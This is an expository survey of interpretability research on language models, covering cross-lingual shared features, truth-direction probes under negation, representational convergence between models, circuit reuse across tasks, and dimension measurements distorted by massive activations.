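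Positive sentiment is a very broad property, so Wu and colleagues also tested a narrower one, the difference between "two" and "three". They extracted a vector for this difference from sums written out in English words, then added it when Llama was completing "4=1+", which it would normally complete with "3". At the best strength, the model wrote "4=1+2+1" or the equivalent in more than 90% of cases. The switch from 3 to 2 is good evidence that English number words and digits share directions. The extra "+1" is weaker evidence, because once the 2 has been written, the model can work out the remainder from the text.

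Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares parts of a computation across several languages. Researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages and examined its features, which are directions that a separate tool extracts from the model's activity. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language. These triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

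*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a January 2026 paper, repeated the study on individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. It found neurons for the concept in the early and middle layers, and neurons for the relevant scale (such as size) in the middle layers. Neurons for the language appeared throughout the network and were most numerous at the end. No single neuron represented "antonym" in every prompt. This is compatible with the antonym function vector, since a direction can be spread over many neurons, but it means the shared part is not one small component.

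A prompt in one language may fail to activate a circuit that other languages share. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different mixes of languages. In the model trained on 90% English data, the Arabic prompt for the opposite of "men" didn't activate a group of gender-related features that most other languages activated, and the model answered incorrectly. When the researchers added the missing activity, the model answered correctly in Arabic. So the later layers could produce the Arabic word from the shared features, but the Arabic prompt hadn't activated those features strongly enough.

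### Facts that do not cross between languages

The language of a question makes a large difference to whether a model can recall an obscure fact. It would make little difference if the model kept its facts in a store common to all languages. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) asked models 384 questions in 12 languages. The questions came from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of those languages, and one asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films (Tobias Meister). The study counted how often a model that knew the answer in the article's language could also give it in the other 11. GPT-4o had the best score, 67%.

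Results for individual language pairs vary widely around the average. When asked in Indonesian, Gemini 2.0 Pro recalled every fact it had recalled in German, but when asked in Japanese, it recalled only 23.5% of those it had recalled in Portuguese. Indonesian is unrelated to German but uses the same alphabet, and sharing an alphabet seems to matter more than belonging to the same language family.

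Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, repeated the test on 20 more recent models and added two tests of reasoning. They asked each question ten times in each language. For every question they compared $s$, the share of correct answers in the source language, with $t$, the average share in the other languages, and fitted the line

$$t = ms.$$

The slope $m$, which the table gives as a percentage, is 1 if nothing gets lost between languages. Unlike a count of right answers, it doesn't rise merely because a model knows more. "Older" is the median for models whose training data ends before January 2025, and "newer" is the median for models with later data. The script columns average over all the models.

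| Test | Older | Newer | Same script | Different script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 91 | 98 | 90 | 89 |
| Academic multiple choice | 73 | 88 | 79 | 81 |
| ECLeKTic (facts) | 65 | 75 | 79 | 62 |

Reasoning now carries over almost completely, and a change of script hurts only the recall of facts. Bajpai and colleagues describe progress on facts as stalled. That is a little harsh given the ten-point rise in the table, but the rise disappears when they sort the models by how well they fit a common trend instead of strictly by date. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74 on the facts and Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.

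The difficulty is probably in getting from a name to the facts about it. Neel Nanda noted in his review of the J-space work that models retrieve facts as soon as they read a name. If so, much of the lookup happens before the middle layers have a language-neutral representation, and an unfamiliar spelling might not trigger it. Hints help, as this would predict. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from raised its score from 62% to 70%, and giving it the title of the original article raised it to 76%. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering raised its slope from 60 to 82. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) likewise finds that exploring a question in several languages improves recall. Many of these facts are in the model, but retrieving them depends on the language of the question.

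Goldman and colleagues can't be sure that a fact appeared in only one language during training. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued training a small English model (572 million parameters) on Persian text from which they had deleted every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 facts. The model then had to pick the right answer from five plausible ones. In Persian, it got 40% right among the facts it knew in English and 24% among those it didn't. If 24% is what guessing achieves, only about a fifth of its English knowledge carried over. Facts about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English data hardly carried over at all.

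This is probably a lower bound on sharing. The model had never seen these names in Persian script, so it may have failed to identify the person and therefore never retrieved the fact. When Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences that revealed nothing relevant, the score fell to 36%, but such sentences give the model little help in identifying the person.

Training can also produce separate copies of the same knowledge. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, gave small models up to eight copies of the vocabulary, so that "apple" was a different token in each artificial language. The text was otherwise the same English, so the ideal solution is to treat the copies alike. But a model with 42 million parameters and eight copies needed about five times as many training steps as a model with one copy to reach the same prediction accuracy.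 The penalty vanished when the copies started with identical embeddings, which shows that a shared solution exists but ordinary training doesn't find it.

Adding translated pairs helped surprisingly little. The models soon translated almost perfectly, but with only a few copies they still gained nothing outside translation from what the languages had in common. This is an extreme case, because real languages share names, numerals and much of their structure. The experiments also stop at about a billion parameters, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about multilingual training in larger models. Still, the experiment shows that training does not always merge representations when merging would be efficient.

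### One direction for truth

Truthfulness is a good test of whether a direction works across topics, because true statements about cities and true statements about animals have almost no words in common. (Researchers have also proposed general directions for character traits and for misaligned behaviour.) To find a truth direction, a researcher collects true and false statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and records the residual stream at the end of each. The simplest candidate is the difference between the two averages,

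$$d = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

The dot product of $d$ with a new statement's activation is then a truth score. Other methods train a probe on the same activations. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes trained on one set of statements often worked on others, and that changing activations along the direction could make a model treat false statements as true.

Probes for truth have more trouble with negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements at each layer and tested them on negated versions, such as "Paris is not in France". A probe's score was the chance that it rated a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing. Probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on statements like those in their training set. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to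 0, which means they almost always rated the false statement above the true one. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well.

Two overlapping signals would produce exactly this reversal. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $m$ be 1 if the words in it go together, like "Paris" and "France", and −1 if they don't. Suppose that the relevant part of the activation is

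$$h = \tau\,t + m\,u,$$

with $t$ and $u$ perpendicular. In ordinary statements, $m$ always equals $\tau$, so the difference of averages is $d = 2(t + u)$ and the method can't tell truth from association. In negated statements $m = -\tau$, because "Paris is not in France" puts matching words in a false sentence. The score becomes

$$d \cdot h = 2\tau\left(\|t\|^2 - \|u\|^2\right).$$

The probe works if $t$ is longer than the association signal $u$, and gets everything backwards if $u$ is longer. Early layers may well represent which words go together before later layers represent whether the sentence is true. Bürger and colleagues proposed a similar account in 2024, with one direction for truth in general and another that flips under negation. Training on a balanced mix of ordinary and negated statements cancels $u$ and leaves $2t$.

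The language model matters as well as the layer. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2024 that probes fail to generalise across negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes this and argues that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. For each of six topics, it trains probes on ordinary statements and tests them on negated statements that contain the same knowledge. But it counts any score above 0.5 as success, so a probe only slightly better than guessing would pass.

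This evidence suggests that some models can have a fairly general truth direction in their middle layers. Good results on familiar statements don't show that a researcher has found it, because a probe that detects association would do equally well on them. An overseer using a probe from layer 6 would get reversed readings on statements containing the word "not".

### Do separate models converge?

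The most ambitious claim that models represent concepts alike is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the view that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture and training data, and even between models of text and models of images. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

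Two models rarely have matching axes, and may not even have the same number of dimensions, so the main test compares neighbours. Take $n$ items, such as pictures with captions, and run the captions through a text model $A$ and the pictures through an image model $B$. For each item $i$, find the $k$ nearest other items in each model, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

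$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues used $k = 10$. If four of a beach caption's ten nearest neighbors in the text model are also among the ten nearest in the image model, that item scores 0.4. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves the score unchanged, so two models like the ones Oskin compared could still get a perfect score.

The raw score has to be compared with chance. With 1,024 items, random neighbours would give about 0.01, and with a million items about 0.00001. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score also rises to 1 automatically as $k$ approaches the size of the whole collection. It adds that people usually cite the hypothesis in a much broader form than the experiments tested.

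Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that making a network wider or deeper can also raise similarity scores without any more real agreement. Deeper networks have more chances of a high score because researchers often combine scores over many pairs of layers. To correct the scores, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that captions no longer match pictures, recompute the score many times, and compare the real score with these chance scores.

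After this correction, most of the apparent convergence on measures of overall geometry disappeared. Different networks still gave items similar near neighbours, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are close to each other.

This is a substantial retreat from the original theory. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that the idealised argument for the Platonic hypothesis implies models should agree on the distances between items, which the neighbour score never tested. Suppose one model places "dog" at distance 1 from "wolf" and 2 from "cat", and another places it at distances 1 and 50. With $k = 1$, "wolf" is the nearest neighbour of "dog" in both models, so the overlap is perfect. Even perfect agreement for every value of $k$ shows only that the models always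 agree on which of two items is closer to a third.

### Translating between models without paired texts

Stronger evidence that models represent concepts alike comes from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that converts one model's vectors into another's. It learns the conversion without paired vectors, produced by running the same texts through both models, which are usually used to fit such a map. Instead, it learns an adapter for each model and a shared translator, which together bring vectors from both models into a common space.

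This can only work if the two collections of vectors have similar and distinctive enough shapes, much as someone could line up two unlabelled maps by their coastlines. In two of the tests, the translated vector was closest to the correct text's real vector in 99% and 95% of cases, and the correct match ranked about 1.2 on average. A baseline that tried to match the two collections as a whole had average ranks above 2,600 and almost never put the correct text first.

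The result is hard to explain unless these models organise texts in similar ways. Language models in general are probably less alike than it suggests, because developers usually train embedding models specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together, and that shared goal accounts for part of the common structure. The vectors are also final outputs, so they don't show whether the models computed them in the same way, let alone through one small bottleneck.

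Even if two models represented concepts identically, that wouldn't show that they have a bottleneck, since a model matches an exact copy of itself with or without one. Two models could also each pass all their tasks through one narrow channel and still represent its contents differently.

### Sharing a direction without depending on it

Within a single model, a common direction is also weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it looks. Suppose a model records a concept along two directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, in every language and on every topic. Then $d_1$ is not a bottleneck if the later layers read only $d_2$, or if they respond to either direction. In the first case, a probe on $d_1$ will be accurate everywhere, but steering along $d_1$ will do nothing. In the second, steering along $d_1$ will work everywhere, but $d_2$ will still carry the concept when $d_1$ is removed.

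The first of these cases resembles a result about closely related languages. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), researchers looked for features that determine which language a model writes in. For pairs such as Ukrainian and Russian, a small set of features captured 91 to 95% of the direction that separates the two languages at the last token. But none of the features they identified made the model switch from one language to the other, so something else determined the choice of language.

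Languages can also share components without sharing directions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that different languages use a similar set of components in Gemma-2 2B, but that the signals passing through them cluster by language.

Most of the evidence for universal directions comes from reading them in a model's activations or adding them to those activations. Wu and colleagues showed that an English sentiment vector is enough to change Spanish text, but not that Spanish sentiment depends on that vector. Testing for dependence would mean removing the English direction while the model writes in Spanish and checking whether the model can still tell a good review from a bad one. The same experiment with the truth direction would need to cover many topics and negated statements, and compare the results with those from removing random directions.

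## The case against: tasks share general-purpose parts, not a bottleneck

Researchers can more easily test whether tasks depend on the same component than whether they depend on the same direction, because they can remove a component and see which tasks the model gets worse at. They usually do this by comparing circuits, the small sets of components they find responsible for particular behaviours. An early comparison found that two quite different tasks had nearly the same circuit. More recent work suggests that many of the components tasks share are ones the model needs for almost everything.

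### Two tasks with mostly the same heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In indirect object identification, or IOI, the model reads something like "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a coin to" and should continue with "Anna". In the coloured-objects task, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then has to name the colour of the pencil. The model solves both in three steps:

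1. Some heads detect that a word has occurred before ("Tom" or "pencil").
2. Other heads use this to tell later heads where to look. In IOI, inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. In coloured objects, content-gatherer heads point them towards the right object.
3. Mover heads copy the word they attend to into the prediction.

Of the 32 heads that matter most for either task, 25 (78%) matter for both. Only IOI relies on the three inhibition heads and on a negative mover head, which makes the word it attends to less likely, while the three content gatherers are used only for coloured objects.

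GPT-2 Medium always answers the colour question with one of the three colours listed, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The four IOI heads are active during this task but give no useful signal. When Merullo and colleagues forced them to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

Choosing where the heads should attend required knowing the right answer, so this jump is less impressive than it looks. Forcing only the negative mover head, which lowers the scores of the wrong colours, already gave 78.1%. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours once the inhibition heads were attending to those colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. So the link between inhibition heads and mover heads still works in a task that doesn't normally use it.

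Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured-objects task because it seemed to need a similar strategy to IOI, and they note that other tasks share far less. In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. This task and IOI have essentially no heads or behaviours in common in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 Medium, 3 of the 18 components for greater-than also belong to the IOI circuit, and 4 belong to the coloured-objects circuit. The 78% figure also covers only attention heads, because the comparison of the two main tasks left out the MLP blocks.

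### Testing whether a circuit belongs to its task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether the circuits for unrelated tasks differ once MLP blocks are included. Their six tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The five models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. Li and Subramani looked for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, of which each model has between 234 and 1,188 in total. They also looked for circuits made of individual MLP neurons, of which each model has between 229,376 and 350,208.

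To find a circuit, they pair each prompt $x$ with a corrupted prompt $x'$ that has a different answer. They then estimate the effect of patching each component with a method called EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. The score of component $c$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)\cdot \overline{\nabla_{a_c} L},$$

where $a_c$ is the component's output and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. The bar means that the gradient is an average over five points between the two inputs. A component scores highly if its output differs between the prompts and the answer is sensitive to that output. As a check, Li and Subramani use a second method, relevance patching or RelP, which computes the gradient by different rules.

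For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they keep the 10% of components with the largest scores, which gives a set $C_i$ for prompt $i$. The task's circuit $S$ consists of the components that appear in at least half of these sets. They then measure three things. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's own set that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

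Necessity compares accuracy after ablating the circuit with accuracy after ablating a random set $R$ of the same size from outside it:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R \text{ removed}) - \text{acc}(S \text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}.$$

For specificity, write $\Delta_A^B$ for the number of points that task $A$ loses when the researchers ablate the circuit of task $B$. The specificity gap of $A$ is

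$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A}\Delta_A^B.$$

If the gap is near zero, ablating a task's own circuit hurts it no more than ablating some other task's circuit.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean, in points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

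Component-level circuits contain nearly the same parts for every prompt of a task, but those parts aren't specific to the task. Ablating a neuron-level circuit hurts its own task much more than others, but few of its neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani found this contrast when they ablated by setting outputs to zero, and it held when they used average outputs instead. With averages, the gaps between damage to a circuit's own task and damage to other tasks were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

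The component-level gap may still be misleadingly small, because the ablations remove so much of the model. Under EAP-IG, every task's circuit contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks, and the addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B contains all 28. A model that loses this many blocks may fail at every task, whichever circuit the blocks came from. The gap would then be near zero even if the circuits differed in important ways.

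The RelP results fit this explanation. In the two Gemma models, where RelP circuits contain at most half of the MLP blocks, the average gap is about 13 points. In the other three models, most RelP circuits contain more than half, and the gap is close to zero. The necessity scores have a related weakness. Li and Subramani say that the random set contains as many heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, but when a circuit has more than half of the blocks, too few remain outside it to match that number.

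### How much overlap to expect by chance

Li and Subramani measure the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of components in both divided by the number in either. If two tasks each selected a random fraction $p$ of a model's components, they would have about $p^2$ of all components in common and would cover $2p - p^2$ between them. The expected overlap is therefore

$$J \approx \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p},$$

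which is about 0.05 for $p = 0.1$. The EAP-IG circuits of different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56, more than ten times as much.

That baseline is too low, though, because it assumes heads and MLP blocks are equally likely to be selected, while EAP-IG selects a much larger share of the blocks. A typical circuit in Llama 3.2 3B contains 20 of the 28 MLP blocks but only 38 of the 672 heads. Two random selections of this makeup would share about 14 blocks ($20^2/28$) and 2 heads ($38^2/672$). That is 16 of the roughly 100 components found in at least one of them, or an overlap of 0.16. The table repeats the calculation for two other models, using the average circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report.

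| Model | MLP blocks in a typical circuit | Heads in a typical circuit | Overlap expected by chance | Actual overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 of 26 | 1 or 2 of 208 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 of 28 | 38 of 672 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32 of 36 | 65 of 1,152 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

In Llama and Qwen, the circuits overlap about twice as much as chance predicts. In Gemma, most of the overlap arises because nearly every MLP block is in every circuit. The tasks do select some of the same parts, but the overlap exceeds chance by much less than the gap between 0.56 and 0.05 suggests.

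### What the six tasks have in common

In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. If each circuit had its usual number of blocks but they were chosen at random, all six would share only about three blocks, so chance does not explain the overlap.

The three heads seem to have general roles. One attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that are inactive at that moment. Another attends to the parts of the prompt relevant to the task, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. The third attends to both the start marker and the prompt, including the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

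Li and Subramani didn't examine what the fourteen blocks do. They suggest that MLP blocks store knowledge and turn tokens into a form that later layers can use, which every task needs. If so, ablating the fourteen blocks harms both addition and IOI because the model can do very little without them. The two tasks might then share no steps beyond the basic processing of text.

A bottleneck should also be small, and this core is small only in its number of components. Its 17 parts are 2.4% of the model's 700, but 14 of them are MLP blocks, each with three matrices of 3,072 by 8,192 weights. Together, those blocks hold more than a billion weights, about a third of the model. They also don't close off other routes, since information already in the residual stream can continue past them.

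Two tasks can also use the same block without using the same part of it. Because of superposition, a block may hold both the features that addition needs and unrelated features that IOI needs. The neuron-level circuits support this, since their overlap is at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except the two sets of science questions, where it is between 0.35 and 0.56.

The tasks aren't completely separate, even at the level of neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removes 55 to 72% of the model's accuracy on the colour and science questions, but ablating another task's circuit also removes 26 to 31%. The neurons that recur across a task's prompts are not always the ones the model uses to solve it. For example, ablating the neuron circuit for IOI leaves accuracy on IOI unchanged.

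Another experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, may explain why. It used features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many directions, each rarely active. Ablating the features that recurred across IOI prompts had no effect on accuracy, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

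### Whether one task's circuit can do another's work

Li and Subramani's ablations test what a task needs. A test of sufficiency keeps one task's circuit intact, feeds corrupted activations to everything else, and checks what the model can still do. Researchers often run it on edges, the connections by which one component reads another's output, because two tasks could use the same components but connect them differently. They score the result as

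$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m - m_0},$$

where $m$ is the performance of the full model, $m_C$ that of the circuit, and $m_0$ that of the fully corrupted model. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found circuits for two tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, each with 5% of the edges, and tested each circuit on both tasks. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. When they searched for a circuit using an equal mixture of the two tasks, 28% of the edges in the resulting circuit belonged to both single-task circuits and 70% to only one of them.

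Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found a similar pattern across ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The median overlap in edges between two tasks was 0.11, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance for circuits of this size. Every circuit included every MLP block, and most of the edges common to all tasks ran from one MLP block to another, forming what they call an "MLP backbone". Removing the backbone shrank the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only to 0.10, so the tasks must also share other edges, which differ from pair to pair. When one task's circuit was used to perform another task, the median score was between 0.01 and 0.14, depending on the kinds of task.

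These results rule out a shared part that can perform most of each task on its own, but not a shared channel in the middle of the network. If addition and entity binding both passed through one narrow channel, each would still need its own connections into and out of it, so each task's circuit would still fail at the other task.

Circuits also often fail to transfer between variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues made such variants by, for example, changing the sentence structure or the position of the relevant item. Circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of the 136 pairs they compared. In Qwen2.5 7B, the entity-binding circuit for the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that item but 0.27 on the eighth. Recalling the first item and recalling the eighth are presumably more closely related than addition and grammar, so a failure to transfer is weak evidence that two tasks are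 unrelated.

Low overlap is even weaker evidence. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five small models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different edges but worked on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. Even substantial overlap predicts little about transfer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports two circuits in GPT-2 small that share 58% of their components, one for naming a word's category and one for naming the country of a capital city. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

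### The reply that reuse is real

Other studies have found that closely related tasks use common parts. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found the same few attention heads in the circuits for three tasks that involve continuing a sequence, such as numerals or number words. Ablating a single MLP block reduced performance on all three tasks by more than 90%. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small model on ten ways of editing a string. Its circuit for repeating a string could also copy one, which makes sense because repeating a string means copying it twice. They also combined circuits into new ones for more complex operations. The data were designed to reward reuse, though, so an ordinary language model may reuse its parts less.

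Li and Subramani acknowledge a more favourable reading of their result, in which training may lead a model to develop a few general operations, such as retrieving an item from the text or binding a property to an object, and to apply them wherever they fit. This reuse could help explain how models generalise to tasks they haven't seen. On this view, we shouldn't expect every task to have its own circuit, and the common core is worth studying in its own right. Function-vector heads would be an example of such reuse.

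This reply is compatible with most of the criticism, because a model can reuse a retrieval operation in a hundred tasks without sending them all through one bottleneck. But the reply counts against dismissing the shared parts as mere infrastructure, since the inhibition and mover heads that Merullo and colleagues studied perform an identifiable step, choosing among competing words in the text.

Addition is an exception to the pattern of common parts, and it shows that components can be specific to a task even at this coarse level. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the components both tasks use from the components only one uses, and ablated each group separately. They used a stricter definition here, counting a component only if it appeared in every prompt's set. For the other five tasks, ablating the common components did the most damage. For addition, ablating the components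 that only addition uses removed 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% for the other tasks. Some of these components are probably MLP blocks, since the addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B has all 28 and the other tasks' circuits have only 16 to 21.

### Methods that disagree about the circuit

All of these counts depend on how researchers find the circuit, and the methods agree poorly. In Li and Subramani's results, changing the method alters the circuit more than changing the task does. Their EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task in the same model have an average component-level overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an overlap of 0.56.

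Smaller changes can also alter which circuit researchers find. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing two settings of EAP-IG on the greater-than task reduced the overlap with the typical circuit to 0.086. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that EAP-IG finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution, and proposes a more stable variant.

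Some of this disagreement may be harmless. If a model has several routes to the same answer, a search can keep one and discard the others, and small differences in the data may determine which it keeps. Makou and colleagues argue that this happened in their copying task. Such redundancy would itself be evidence against a bottleneck.

Li and Subramani found the contrast between components and neurons with both of their methods, so it is more trustworthy than any particular list of parts. The list of 17 components common to all six tasks comes from EAP-IG alone, applied to one 3-billion-parameter model on tasks that don't require the model to write out several steps.

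## Whether a low measured dimension means a narrow channel

Circuit studies look for a bottleneck by counting the components that tasks share. Much of the other evidence comes from measurements of dimension. A model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but its measured activity seems to vary along only ten or twenty. Some researchers take this as a sign that different tasks pass through a narrow channel. Critics reply that the low number can come from a few very large activation values, the choice of prompts or the formula used to calculate it. They are mostly right about the measurements, although a narrow channel could still exist.

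### One enormous direction

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few values in the residual stream are far larger than the rest, sometimes 100,000 times larger. In Llama 2 7B, these massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates out of 4,096, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They hardly change with the input, and the model depends on them as a kind of built-in constant.

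Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight must go somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token, which adds almost nothing to their output.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how the huge values arise. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP block in the second layer strongly amplifies inputs that point in one particular direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention heads treat it the same way in every prompt and push it towards that direction. This happens for more than 99% of the words in the vocabulary. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the huge values stay there until an MLP block near the end adds matching values of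 the opposite sign. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single channel in the input to the amplifying block controls whether a token develops these huge values.

One such direction can ruin a measure of effective dimension. Eigenvalues of 4, 4, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of about 2.9. With a fifth eigenvalue of 1,000, the ratio becomes

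$$PR = \frac{(1000 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1)^2}{1000^2 + 4^2 + 4^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = \frac{1{,}020{,}100}{1{,}000{,}034} \approx 1.02.$$

The original four directions vary exactly as much as before, and later layers can still read them.

Not every low figure has this cause. If one direction holds a share $p$ of the variance, the participation ratio can't exceed $1/p^2$, so a ratio of ten means that no direction holds more than about 32% of the variance. A single enormous direction therefore can't explain the ratio of roughly ten that Oskin measured in the middle layers of small models, although several large ones could.

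### A peak and a valley in the middle layers

Two research groups have reported apparently opposite findings about the middle layers. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a peak in dimension. They ran five models of about 7 billion parameters on 20-token excerpts of ordinary text and recorded the vector at the last token. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20 of 32. It was much lower on shuffled text and absent in untrained models. Around the peak, probes for grammar and meaning reached nearly their best accuracy, while probes for superficial properties such as sentence length got worse. They concluded that the model first forms an abstract representation of the text at this peak.

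Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the compression valley *Layer by Layer* (2025) had reported in the middle layers appears at the same depth as massive activations and attention sinks. The models they studied had 410 million to 120 billion parameters.

The two groups use different formulas. Cheng and colleagues estimate dimension from distances between neighbouring points. The simplest estimator of this kind, TwoNN, takes the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, which leads to

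$$\Pr\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} \le \mu\right) = 1 - \mu^{-d}.$$

In $d$ dimensions, the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 for points on a line, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.035 in twenty, so neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. The estimate is the $d$ that best fits the observed ratios. Cheng and colleagues used a version called GRIDE, which compares more distant neighbours, typically the 32nd and the 64th, because noise distorts the smallest distances.

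This is a nonlinear dimension, usually called "intrinsic dimension", a term fine-tuning researchers use for something else. Points along a coiled wire have a nonlinear dimension of one, but no line or flat sheet contains them all. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both nonlinear and linear dimension on the same language model vectors. The nonlinear dimension was around ten, whatever the model's width. The number of linear directions needed to capture 99% of the variance was in the thousands, and it grew in proportion to the width. So a nonlinear dimension of ten doesn't mean that an overseer could follow the model's activity by watching ten directions.

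Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead use a linear measure. They stack the vectors of all the tokens in one prompt into a matrix, take its singular values $\sigma_j$, and compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

Like the participation ratio, $e^H$ is roughly a count of the directions in use. They prove that one very long vector forces this count down. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ is the total squared length of the others, and $\alpha$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the others align with the first, then

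$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}.$$

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and the first token's vector has length 1,000 while the others each have length 1. Then $M$ is a million and $R$ is 999, so the largest component accounts for at least 99.9% of the total even if $\alpha$ is zero, and $e^H$ is below 1.02 whatever the other 999 tokens are.

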